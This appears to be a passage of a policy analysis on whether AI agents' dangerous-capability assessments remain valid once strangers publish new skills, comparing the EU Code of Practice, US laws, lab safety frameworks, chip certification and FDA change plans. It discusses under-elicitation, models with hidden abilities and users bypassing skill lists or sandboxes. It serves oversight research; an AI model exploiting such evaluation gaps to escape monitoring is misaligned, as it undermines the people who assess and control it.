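Suppose the developer releases the agent on December 1, 2026. On January 20, someone with no connection to the company publishes a skill for network administrators. The agent solves 118 of the 200 tasks (59%) with this skill, even though the developer has changed nothing.

| Duty | Clause | Does it apply to the new skill? |
|---|---|---|
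| Leave a margin for later gains | Measure 4.1 | Clearly |
| Monitor the model after release | Measure 3.5 | Clearly, but how closely to watch registries is arguable |
| Update the report if the justification fails | Measure 7.6 | Arguable, and depends on how much the skill helps |
| Finish a new assessment before users get the change | Measure 7.6 | Probably not, since the developer didn't make the change |
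| Send an updated report every six months | Measure 7.6 | Usually, but the scope of the exceptions is arguable |

Under Measure 3.5, a company must keep gathering information about a model's capabilities and affordances, which include the tools it can use. If the company runs its own agent, it must monitor the model as part of that agent. Companies have more freedom over the method, as they must take the Code's examples into account but needn't adopt all of them. These include public leaderboards, rewards for people who report flaws, and watching code repositories, forums and social media to see how people use the model. It would be hard to defend never looking at the registry from which the agent installs skills, but a developer that watched ClawHub and missed a skill on a small site has probably done enough.

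Someone outside the company might find the skill first. The company must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment. The company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

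Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been "materially undermined". One example is a material change in capabilities or affordances through "access to additional tools". The developer could object that a skill isn't a tool. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the two, and a skill that contains only text gives the agent no new operation. The developer could also object that the model hasn't changed, because anyone could have written the same skill on the day of release.

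Neither objection is strong. The clause mentions tools only as an example and doesn't specify who has to supply them. If the skill didn't change what the model could do, then the model already had the capability and the first assessment missed it. The same measure also lists developments that suggest the assessment is "materially inaccurate" as a reason for an update, so the developer has grounds to update it whether the agent has changed or the first assessment was wrong.

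What counts as material would be harder to settle. A skill that raised the score from 54% to 55% wouldn't undermine the justification, because the margin was meant to absorb gains of that size. If a skill raised it to 59%, only one point of the margin would be left, much less than the score's standard error, so the original justification would have very little support.

The Code is less strict about timing. If a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the full assessment and update the report before it offers the change to users. Turning on skill installation in an existing agent would arguably be such a change. For a stranger's skill, the company only has to finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of grounds for an update, then send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. People can use the skill in the meantime. A company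 that monitors carelessly will learn of those grounds later, so in practice this duty depends on how well the company monitors.

### The six-month report and its exceptions

For its most capable models, a company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a full assessment. The company can reuse any parts of the previous assessment that are still appropriate. Six months would be too long in the running example. If the agent's score rose 1.5 points a month, it would reach the threshold on April 1 and be at 63% when the report came due on June 1.

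The company doesn't have to send the report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last one. An agent with an open toolset could qualify for this exemption only if "affordances" means just what the developer itself provides, because the contents of the registry change every day.

A company can also skip the report if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. Because of this exception and the restriction to a company's most capable models, a developer that releases a stronger model every few months may never owe a six-month report on the old one, even if thousands of people keep using it with new skills. The duty to update the report when the justification fails would still apply to the old model.

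The last exception is for a model that is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment. The company has to show, among other things, that the model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. Running those benchmarks without skills could mislead the company, because two models can score the same without skills but differ with them, as two harnesses did in SkillsBench.

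Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests between full assessments, at points the company chooses and justifies, such as fixed dates or changes in affordances. These tests don't have to meet the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2. The small monthly test described earlier would qualify, and the Code doesn't prevent a company from naming a registry's growth as a reason for another test.

### Enforcement since August 2026

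On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

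The Code is voluntary, so a company that misses one of the Code's deadlines doesn't break the law by that alone. The Commission would have to show that the company had breached the Act itself. But a signatory that ignored the clauses on elicitation could no longer cite the Code as proof of compliance, and a company that never signed has to persuade the Commission in some other way. Nobody can be sure how the Commission would treat a public skill written by a stranger until it decides such a case.

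The AI Office may also struggle to notice one. The experts who led the drafting complained in July 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow developments at the frontier of AI. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, they asked for a foresight unit and for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

The Office can ask a company how its model fits into wider AI systems, including how the software components work together. Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep a detailed description of this for at least ten years after release. The description only has to cover what the company is aware of, so a company that has paid little attention to registries will have little to hand over.

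### American and British expectations

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The framework must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The act has no rule on tools that other people add. Installing a public skill doesn't change the model itself, so it almost certainly wouldn't require a new report.

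The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, came closer to addressing the problem. It required developers to test whether someone could combine a model with other software in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A skill with scripts fits that description. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on terms that brought it closer to California's law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes companies' own safety frameworks as a foundation for both state laws and the EU's rules, which may help explain why so much of this legislation deals with models.

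The federal government has relied on voluntary testing. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Tests in that period would come too early to cover skills published after release.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies across the industry to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with the kind of access employees have. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants legislation to require them, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on the pace of development. None of these categories refers to tools that users add, but embedded evaluators could load a new skill into a released agent and rerun the tests without waiting for the next model.

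The UK AI Security Institute and NIST offer methods but can't compel a developer to use them. The institute adjusts elicitation to different kinds of malicious user, which resembles the first requirement of Appendix 3.2. NIST's concept of solution contamination helps evaluators decide what a skill may contain during a test. Neither idea determines when a developer should retest a released agent.

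### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July and was still at that version on December 2. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company offers to the public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. Agents already in use are therefore reviewed again even if Anthropic hasn't changed them.

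The report has to give evidence about each model's capabilities, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to repeat its tests with the latest skills. A new skill doesn't trigger an extra report either. Anthropic must produce one when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly. If someone published an important skill the day after one report's cutoff date, the next report to cover it could be almost seven months away.

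An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, addressed the problem more directly. Anthropic committed to reassessing its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power, or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. A reasonable evaluator would have counted skills among those enhancements. The policy also required evaluators to match the efforts they expected from potential adversaries. The complete rewrite of February 2026 dropped these rules, and the current policy mentions elicitation only in its list of past changes.

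Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a fair reason not to prescribe particular tests, which go out of date quickly, but it is less convincing as a reason to omit any general duty to look for the most a model can do. The older policy included such a duty without prescribing particular tests.

The thresholds themselves leave more room to take skills into account. The one for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on what a well-resourced team could accomplish "using the model". Such a team would install any skill that helped, so Anthropic would need to test with skills to apply the threshold properly. For existing weapons, it has committed to keeping strong safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. A skill that made an agent more helpful with those weapons wouldn't change the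 safeguards the policy requires, but it would make any gap in them more serious.

A bad result wouldn't automatically stop a release. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The current version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It does promise to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

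### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is more explicit about the limits of a single test. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats "any one-time capability elicitation" as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The framework combines "Scalable Evaluations" that take few resources with rarer, more rigorous "Deep Dives", much as the EU Code combines light tests with full assessments.

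The framework also calls for a new assessment if OpenAI significantly changes the conditions in which people use an existing model, for instance by enabling fine-tuning or adding major features. Letting an agent install public skills would fit this description, but the addition of a new skill to a registry would not, because OpenAI wouldn't have changed anything.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows how the company applied the framework to Astra, a new model, in September 2026. OpenAI had earlier thought that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded that Astra did. This means that "with the right tools and access" the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore judged Astra by what it could do when well equipped. By the same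 reasoning, OpenAI should compare an agent's best-case score with the threshold, not the score the agent gets when it chooses its own skills.

Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though the company was still working on a framework for them. These documents concern training, so they wouldn't by themselves lead OpenAI to retest an agent already in public use. For risks after release, OpenAI relies partly on safeguards that block misuse and on monitoring.

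Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, since revised, had the clearest rules for an agent with an open toolset. It called for evaluators to equip a model with a suitable harness and other additions, so that they also assessed the systems people were likely to build with it. It set alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. If progress sped up, the company could test more often or lower the alert threshold. Margin, growth and time are related in the same way in the running example, but the framework gave no figures for them.

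### What developers have reported about their tests

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about their evaluations against the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2. Three of the developers described relevant methods. In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Method | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
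|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power or attempts | Hacking, weapons, alignment | Hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking, AI research, deceptive alignment |
| Special harness | Hacking, weapons | Used, but tests not specified | Hacking, AI research, deceptive alignment |
| Tools | Hacking, weapons | Hacking | Hacking |
| Improved prompts | Weapons | Used, but tests not specified | Hacking, weapons |
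| Version trained not to refuse | Weapons | Used, but tests not specified | None listed |

Only Anthropic reported giving its model tools in weapons tests. If the other two companies gave their models no tools, their tests could have missed the help that a biology skill provides through a script, such as software for analyzing genetic data. OpenAI's description is also too general to tell whether any particular score came from a well-equipped model.

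The number of attempts also varied. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts in hacking tests, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has about a 46% chance of solving a task at least once in 12 attempts and about a 92% chance in 50. The two companies' scores may therefore not be comparable, even though both can accurately report that they used repeated attempts. In its tests of AI research, Google DeepMind split about 32 hours into either 43 short runs or 16 longer ones, which helps to show whether a model benefits more from extra attempts or extra time.

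The comparison found no mention of these methods for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though the developers may have used some of them without saying so. Not mentioning them didn't breach the Code, because only xAI of the five has signed the safety chapter, and it released Grok-4 in July 2025, before the Act's duties for such models began.

Companies that publish their methods can still fall short of their own rules. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It considered the risk of serious under-elicitation low. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline because its teams wanted more time to improve their elicitation.

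Anthropic extended the interval between assessments to six months because its teams had found that frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough testing and better methods. This is a good reason not to demand a full assessment every month, but an agent whose skills keep changing still needs frequent checks.

Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists four limitations in its part on misaligned models in high-stakes settings, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and that capabilities may change suddenly as models get larger. None of the four headings refers to tools or skills added after the assessment.

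The institute's comparison can't show whether developers now test with public skills, because all three models in the table came out before Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. Model Reports would be better evidence, because a signatory has to tell the AI Office how its evaluators elicited the model and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office should therefore be able to see whether an agent had any skills available. The public sees at most a summary, which the Code requires signatories to publish only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

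## How security and medical device certification handle later changes

The EU Code may oblige a developer to update its report when a third party publishes an important skill, but it gives little guidance on how to decide whether the original approval still holds. Certifiers of secure chips and regulators of medical devices have detailed procedures for this, because the products they approve also change after approval. Some smart cards resemble an agent with an open toolset because they accept new applications after customers receive them.

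### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, including the chips in bank cards and passports. The developer pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thorough the examination is. According to *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products*, an introduction by the evaluation laboratory Secura, countries in the main recognition agreement accept each other's certificates up to EAL2.

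The target of evaluation is the part of the product that the laboratory examines, in a particular version. The security target is a document in which the developer describes that part, the threats it should resist, and the assumed surroundings, and claims specific security functions. For example, the developer of a bank card might claim that nobody can read the secret key from the chip, assuming the bank loads the key in a secure building.

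The laboratory reads design documents, runs tests and attempts attacks. This evidence concerns one version in the environment described in the security target, so the certificate covers only that combination. Another version might contain a new flaw, and the same version might fail where the assumptions about its environment don't hold. For the same reason, an agent's score applies only to the configuration tested.

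### Certified products in ordinary use

Critics have long complained that the certified configuration is often one that few people use. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro made this objection to the EAL4 certificate that Windows 2000 received in 2002. The requirements behind it were written for a well-managed group of users who weren't hostile. In Shapiro's reading, the certificate meant little to anyone who connected the computer to the internet, used email, or installed software from developers they didn't completely trust, which is what most offices bought Windows to do.

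A smart card from 2010, the KONA26CC, is a closer parallel to skills. Customers can load their own applications onto the card, but its security target, which is in the sec-certs database of certification documents, excludes those applications from the evaluation. It also excludes the bytecode verifier, a program that checks an application's code before anyone loads it. People carry such a card for its applications, and keeping those applications separate depends partly on that check. A bank that skipped the check would be using a certified card in a way the laboratory never evaluated.

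Developers state these limits in the security target, and a narrow target makes a thorough evaluation affordable. But a buyer who sees only the certificate can easily assume it covers more. A developer that certified its agent without skills would mislead people in the same way if most users later installed some.

### When a change requires a new evaluation

Certifiers call their process for later changes assurance continuity. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the standard, sets out the steps. (Certifiers have since moved to a version from February 2024, which CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) names as the basis for the Swedish rules.)

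The developer begins with an impact analysis:

1. Identify the certified version and all the evidence behind its certificate.
2. List every change to the product and to the way the company develops it.
3. Go through the evidence item by item to find the documents, tests and analyses that each change affects.
4. Update that evidence, test the product again, and judge whether the changes reduce confidence in its security.

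The certification body reads the analysis and decides whether the changes are minor or major. If they are minor, the developer's own tests are usually enough, and the body adds the new version to the existing certificate. This process, called maintenance, can normally continue for up to two years after certification. If the changes are major, the product needs re-evaluation. A laboratory examines the new version, reusing earlier results that still apply, and its findings provide the basis for a new certificate.

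Whether a change counts as minor or major depends on how much it affects confidence in the product's security, so a change that touches many parts can be minor and a change to one small part can be major. New hardware underneath the target of evaluation is usually minor if the connection between the two stays the same. A new security claim is major. A bug fix could be either, and several minor changes can add up to a major one. IPA, which runs the Japanese certification scheme, therefore tells developers to compare a repeatedly changed product with the originally certified version as well as with the last one.

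Agent developers would benefit from the same habit. Suppose a developer updates its harness every month, and each update adds one point to the best-case score. No update looks important compared with the one before, but after six months the updates have together used up the whole 6-point margin in the running example.

A skill published by a stranger is more like a new method of attack than a minor or major change, because the developer has changed nothing. If a researcher publishes a cheap way to extract keys from a chip, every card with that chip is unchanged but less secure than its certificate indicates. CCDB warns that maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since certification. To get that assurance, the certificate holder can request a re-assessment, in which the laboratory repeats its vulnerability analysis of the unchanged product with current methods. An evaluator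 could likewise respond to an important new skill by rerunning the dangerous-capability tests with the skill and reusing the rest of the assessment.

The consequences depend on the result and on whether the company that requested the re-assessment publishes it.

| Result | Report published | Report not published |
|---|---|---|
| The product still resists attack at its certified level | The certificate lasts longer | Nothing changes |
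| The product no longer does | The certificate keeps its original end date, but the lower level becomes public | The certificate moves to the archive as no longer valid |

A company therefore can't hide a failed re-assessment and keep its certificate. But it can avoid the risk of failing by not requesting a re-assessment, and a company that suspects a problem has the most reason not to request one. For agents, re-assessment would need a trigger that the developer doesn't control, such as a fixed date or the EU Code's duty to update the report.

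### Building on a certified layer

Smart cards have layers, such as a chip, an operating system and applications, often made by different companies. Composite evaluation allows a laboratory to rely on an existing certificate for a lower layer when it evaluates the layer above. For example, GEOP02 is a card operating system that runs on Goodix's GSE20 chip (its security target is on sec-certs). The chip and its built-in software already had a certificate at EAL6+, so the laboratory could concentrate on the operating system and on whether it used the chip correctly.

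Composite evaluation works because the chip's certified properties hold for any software that follows the chip's instructions. An agent also has layers, with skills on top of a harness and the harness on top of a model. But a model's score doesn't hold for every combination of harness and skills, because the two can interact, as they did for Qwen3.5-27B. An evaluator can reuse a lower layer's results as a baseline but still has to test the layers together.

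### How an open smart card keeps its certificate

The most relevant rules are in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Certification of "open" smart card products* (2013), which certification bodies from six European countries issued for trial use. An open card can accept new applications after the customer has received it. The laboratory examines the "known" applications during the evaluation, but can't examine "unknown" ones that arrive later. For the certificate to remain meaningful when someone adds an unknown application, four conditions have to hold:

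- The card isolates applications from each other, so that a hostile one can't interfere with the rest.
- Before it activates an application, the card checks that the code is intact and that the proof of verification is authentic.
- Somebody verifies every application against the card's rules before anyone activates it.
- Every application comes with evidence that nobody has altered it since that verification.

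The laboratory tests the first two, which are functions of the card. The other two are duties of the people who load applications, and the certificate lists them as restrictions on use. These restrictions apply to every application, including those that nobody plans to certify.

Suppose a city issues travel cards that hold a payment application, and six months later the public library wants to add its own. A verifier checks the library's code against the rules that protect isolation and signs it. The card checks the signature, then runs the application in a separate area from which it can't read the payment key. The laboratory has never seen the library's application and doesn't need to, because it has tested a more general claim:

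for every application A that obeys the rules C, the card keeps its certified security functions

Someone still has to trust the verifier, so either the person responsible for the cards decides to do so or the developer asks the certification body for a maintenance report. To get the report, the developer must supply the same kind of evidence as for the known applications and describe the main function of each new application.

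Organizational measures, such as guarded premises and staff procedures, can protect the loading process before the card leaves the developer's control. Once a customer has the card, only technical measures count. By this standard, Anthropic's advice to install skills only from trusted sources would not be enough, because users install skills after they have the agent and nothing forces them to follow the advice.

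Isolation doesn't prevent every bad combination. For example, the Joint Interpretation Library says an electronic passport application can't share a card with one that transmits the holder's identity without consent. Each might be acceptable alone, like Spera's skills for reading private files and posting publicly. If a certified application has such restrictions, its developer can't use the simple maintenance route to add unknown applications.

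Certifiers treat an open smart card that doesn't isolate its applications as a closed one. The French agency ANSSI keeps this isolation requirement in its newer version of the rules, *Certification of "open" smart card products* (2022). An agent that reads all its skills into one context and runs their scripts with the same permissions would not meet the requirement.

### When a medical device needs another review

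The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Companies often submit a 510(k) to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is more demanding, and some new kinds of device go through De Novo classification.

The manufacturer of a device cleared through a 510(k) needs a new 510(k) if a later change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) helps companies apply this test to software. According to a summary of the draft by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, a new 510(k) would usually not be needed for a security update that affects nothing else, or for a fix that returns the device to its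 cleared specification. A change that could create a hazard, require a new safeguard or affect clinical functions probably would need one.

This test is a problem for AI devices, because manufacturers may want to retrain a model every time they collect more data. Congress responded in 2022 by explicitly allowing FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

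FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, and the August 2025 edition keeps them:

- A description of the planned modifications. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and an indication of whether software will make them automatically.
- A protocol for making and testing each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the way users will receive the update. If a change fails for a reason that the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and abandon the change.
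- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes, and the effect of making all of them.

The tests compare the modified device with both the original and the last version, which guards against gradual drift, as IPA's rule does. FDA also expects manufacturers to follow the protocol exactly. In one of its hypothetical examples, a company makes a planned improvement to ventilator software but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. A manufacturer that ignores its plan risks seizure of the device or an injunction.

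In another hypothetical example, a hospital monitor detects when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still catches nearly as many real emergencies. After retraining, the manufacturer discovers that the model can also predict instability before it starts. The plan contains no tests for prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability. Skills can also give an agent abilities that nobody planned, but FDA's rule applies here because the manufacturer wants to promote the new ability. A developer wouldn't want to advertise that its agent has become better at hacking, so a rule for agents would have to require tests for unwanted abilities.

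Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, has such a plan. FDA authorized the software in February 2020, before the law changed. FDA was already accepting these plans then, as Al-Faruque (2026) explains in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In August 2026, an international forum of regulators published its own principles for the plans, which require changes to stay within a device's original intended use.

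Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers couldn't identify the barriers. One may be that a company has to know in advance what it will want to change, which is much harder when strangers make the changes, as they do with public skills.

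### Certifying an agent with a fixed list of skills

A developer could treat its agent as a closed card. It would freeze the model, the harness and, say, 25 skills, and program the harness to refuse any skill whose hash didn't match one of those 25. Evaluators would know exactly what they were testing, and the agent couldn't install a stranger's skill by itself. This might suit a hospital or bank that needs only a few functions.

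It would still leave a lot to test, because 25 skills can form about 33.5 million different sets. The smart card rules treat a product with only some of the known applications as certified. That is reasonable when applications can't interfere with each other, but skills can interfere. Razmara and colleagues found that one skill can crowd out another, so an agent might become more capable when the user removes the first skill. Evaluators who tested only the full set of 25 could miss this.

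The fixed list would also be easy to get around, because a skill is mostly text. A user could paste a stranger's instructions into the conversation, or put them in an ordinary file, and ask the agent to follow them. The harness can block a skill from being installed, but a useful agent has to read what its user gives it. If the skill came with a script, the agent could often write its own version from a description. The list would therefore do more to prevent accidents than to prevent deliberate misuse, and the capability assessment would still need a best-case score.

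### Certifying a platform that isolates skills

The developer could instead allow any skill but limit what each can do, as an open card does. Each skill's scripts would run in a separate sandbox with access only to the files they needed. An independent verifier would sign every skill, and the harness would reject unsigned or altered ones. A laboratory could then write hostile skills and try to break the isolation.

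If the attempts failed, the developer could make a claim that also covers unknown skills, such as "no skill can send data to a site outside the approved list". This restriction would deal with many of the combinations that Spera's framework identifies, if the harness also never let private text reach a skill that posts publicly. As with the passport application, the developer would need a rule about how information may move between skills, because separate sandboxes alone don't stop the agent from copying text between them.

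A skill's instructions are harder to isolate than its scripts, because nothing separates two skills once the model reads them in the same context. A developer could run each skill in its own session and pass only the results back to the main agent. But those results may be what a dangerous task requires, and a user could still combine two skills by copying text between sessions.

The arrangement also assumes that the user can't remove it. A smart card's chip protects the isolation even from the cardholder. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer may be able to turn off the sandbox, while a developer that runs the agent on its own servers has much better control. Even on the developer's servers, a platform certificate would do almost nothing to limit what the agent can explain to the user, though it would be valuable for limiting what the agent can reach. Blocking network access would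 stop the agent from breaking into a company directly, but the agent could still write the attack code for the user to run elsewhere.

### Approving a class of skills in advance

A predetermined change control plan for skills might look like this, with the hospital monitor for comparison.

| Part of the plan | Hospital monitor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retraining with more data to reduce false alarms | New spreadsheet skills with no network access |
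| Tests | False alarms fall and sensitivity stays within a fixed margin | Three runs of each of ten bottleneck tasks, with rejection at seven or more successes in the 30 runs |
| Impact assessment | Risks of each change and of all of them together | Effect of the new skill alongside those already approved, and the total gain since release |

The tests would need more runs than this. Suppose the agent succeeds in 10% of runs without the new skill, and the runs are independent. There is then about a 3% chance of rejecting a skill that makes no difference, and about a 16% chance of approving one that triples the success rate to 30%. With 100 runs and rejection at 17 or more successes, those chances fall to about 2% and 0.1%.

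The developer could do this for a small class of skills but not for a whole registry. At ClawHub's growth rate in the spring of 2026, even 30 runs for each new skill would have meant more than 11,000 runs a day. FDA's preference for a limited number of specific changes makes sense here too.

Testing each skill by itself would also miss combinations. Skills A and B from the earlier invented example would both pass, because they help only when the agent has both. To catch such pairs, the developer would have to test each new skill alongside the approved ones. With 200 approved skills, running each new pair 30 times would take 6,000 runs per new skill, though testing skills in bundles would take fewer.

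The plan also needs a limit on the total gain since release. If it only limited each skill to a gain of one point, six skills could together use up the margin without breaking a rule. For instance, the developer could stop approving skills once the best-case score rose from 54% at release to 57%, and run a full assessment before approving any more.

The class is difficult to define. A program can check whether a skill's script connects to a network, but not whether a spreadsheet skill teaches a statistical method that would also help somebody design a weapon. Also, a medical device manufacturer makes every change itself, after testing it. An agent's developer would have that control only if it ran its own registry and blocked all others. Even then, users could paste in the text of a rejected skill, as they could with a fixed list. Pre-approval would suit a company that wants to offer customers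 a growing set of tested skills, but it wouldn't limit what a hostile user could add.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A new application gives a smart card a new use, but it doesn't teach the card's operating system anything. The operating system performs the same fixed operations, such as storing a key or signing a message, whichever application requests them. This is why a laboratory can make a claim about every application that obeys the rules. The equivalent claim about an agent would be:

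for every set of skills S that obeys the rules C, c(m, h, S, b) stays below the capability threshold

Nobody has found rules that would make this true, that a verifier could reliably check, and that would still allow most useful skills. The model uses a skill's text to decide what to do, so a skill can let the same model and harness do things they couldn't do without it. For example, SkillsBench's flood-risk skill gave agents a method they hardly ever found by themselves, but a smart card verifier would have found nothing wrong with the skill.

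The two kinds of assessment also address different failures. A card fails by revealing a secret or accepting a forged command, which its maker, the bank and the cardholder all want to prevent. An agent can help its user plan an attack even if the isolation, the signatures and the skill all work as intended, because the user is the attacker and no skill has to break out of its sandbox.

FDA's limit on intended use is also hard to apply to general agents. A heart ultrasound program has a narrow purpose, so a regulator can tell when a change goes beyond it. A general agent's purpose is to do almost anything on a computer, so nearly every skill falls within it. A developer could declare a narrower purpose, such as office work, which would exclude a skill for breaking into networks. But the agent could still use that skill just as well if someone supplied it.

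Regulators could still borrow the rule that a platform without isolation counts as closed. A developer that tested its agent with no skills, or with a fixed set, would have to say that its results don't apply once a user adds another. To make a broader claim, it would have to state a property that holds even with unknown skills and let a laboratory try to break it. A limit on network access could pass such a test, but a claim that the agent will stay below 60% on dangerous tasks, whatever skills people write, could not.

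## What a result for the model alone still shows

If no laboratory can certify that an agent will stay below a threshold regardless of what skills people write, the usual evaluations need a new justification. Developers mostly publish model-level results, which are attributed to the model itself, without the skills and systems that people later add. Some researchers think these results are losing their value. Others think the model still determines most of what an agent can do, and that additions make only a small difference.

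### The case against relying on the model

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue the first view in their June 2026 position paper. Most efforts to govern advanced AI, they say, assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data that went into training it. A developer can then measure those abilities before release and choose safeguards to match. But people can also make a system more capable without a better base model, and the paper describes three kinds of "non-model gains":

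- Inference gain comes from spending more computing power while the model works, on longer reasoning or more attempts. With a technique called recursive self-aggregation, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI.
- Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, harnesses, narrow fine-tuning and teams of agents. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown security flaw.
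- Asset gain comes from something restricted that the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

A public skill mostly provides systems gain. It can also provide inference gain, for instance by telling the agent to try ten approaches and compare them. A public registry shouldn't provide any asset gain, but it could if someone leaked restricted data on pathogens in a skill, because everyone who installed the skill would then have the data.

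Goemans and colleagues also mention gains that may matter later, including models that keep learning after release. They expect this to involve changes to the model's weights. An agent like Hermes, which writes and revises its own skills, already does something similar without changing its weights.

### Why testing before release becomes less efficient

Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, but many people can afford to build a harness for one, and once somebody has worked out a good harness, others can copy it freely. Goemans and colleagues expect simple additions to help less as models improve, because a strong model can manage without them, while complex arrangements of agents and tools may help more. The developer therefore has more combinations to try with each generation, and a missed capability does more harm when the model is stronger.

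Their alternative standard, what an actor with given resources could elicit over a given period, can be written in the earlier notation:

C(a, t) = highest c(m, h, S, b) over every h, S and b that actor a can obtain by time t

A developer therefore has to name the actor and the date. With an open toolset, C can rise while the actor does nothing, because other people keep adding to the skills the actor could install. Goemans and colleagues concede that even with this standard, a developer may not be able to anticipate everything people will get a model to do.

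They therefore want oversight of the systems that companies build on models, the companies themselves, how people delegate work to agents, and cloud computing. They also want society to be better prepared for attacks that succeed. For example, if a company sold a coding agent that was much more capable than the model inside it, that company would take some responsibility for testing it. This is reasonable for a company with a product and staff, but hard to apply to a hobbyist who publishes a skill and moves on.

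Goemans and colleagues address the objection that the base model still limits what harnesses and extra computing can achieve, since Big Sleep and other famous examples used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available capabilities improve, even if the most capable systems still need the best models. They want to supplement tests of models rather than replace them.

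That reply is about how many people could do harm, but the objection is about the most harm anyone could do. A better reply is that even if the model sets that limit, testing the model without additions may not show where the limit is.

The other objection is that the alternatives are premature or unworkable. Rules for companies can turn into box-ticking, there are too many system builders to supervise, and monitoring cloud customers raises legal and commercial problems. Goemans and colleagues accept these difficulties but think it would be worse to start preparing only after model-level governance had failed.

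### The UK institute's hardest test

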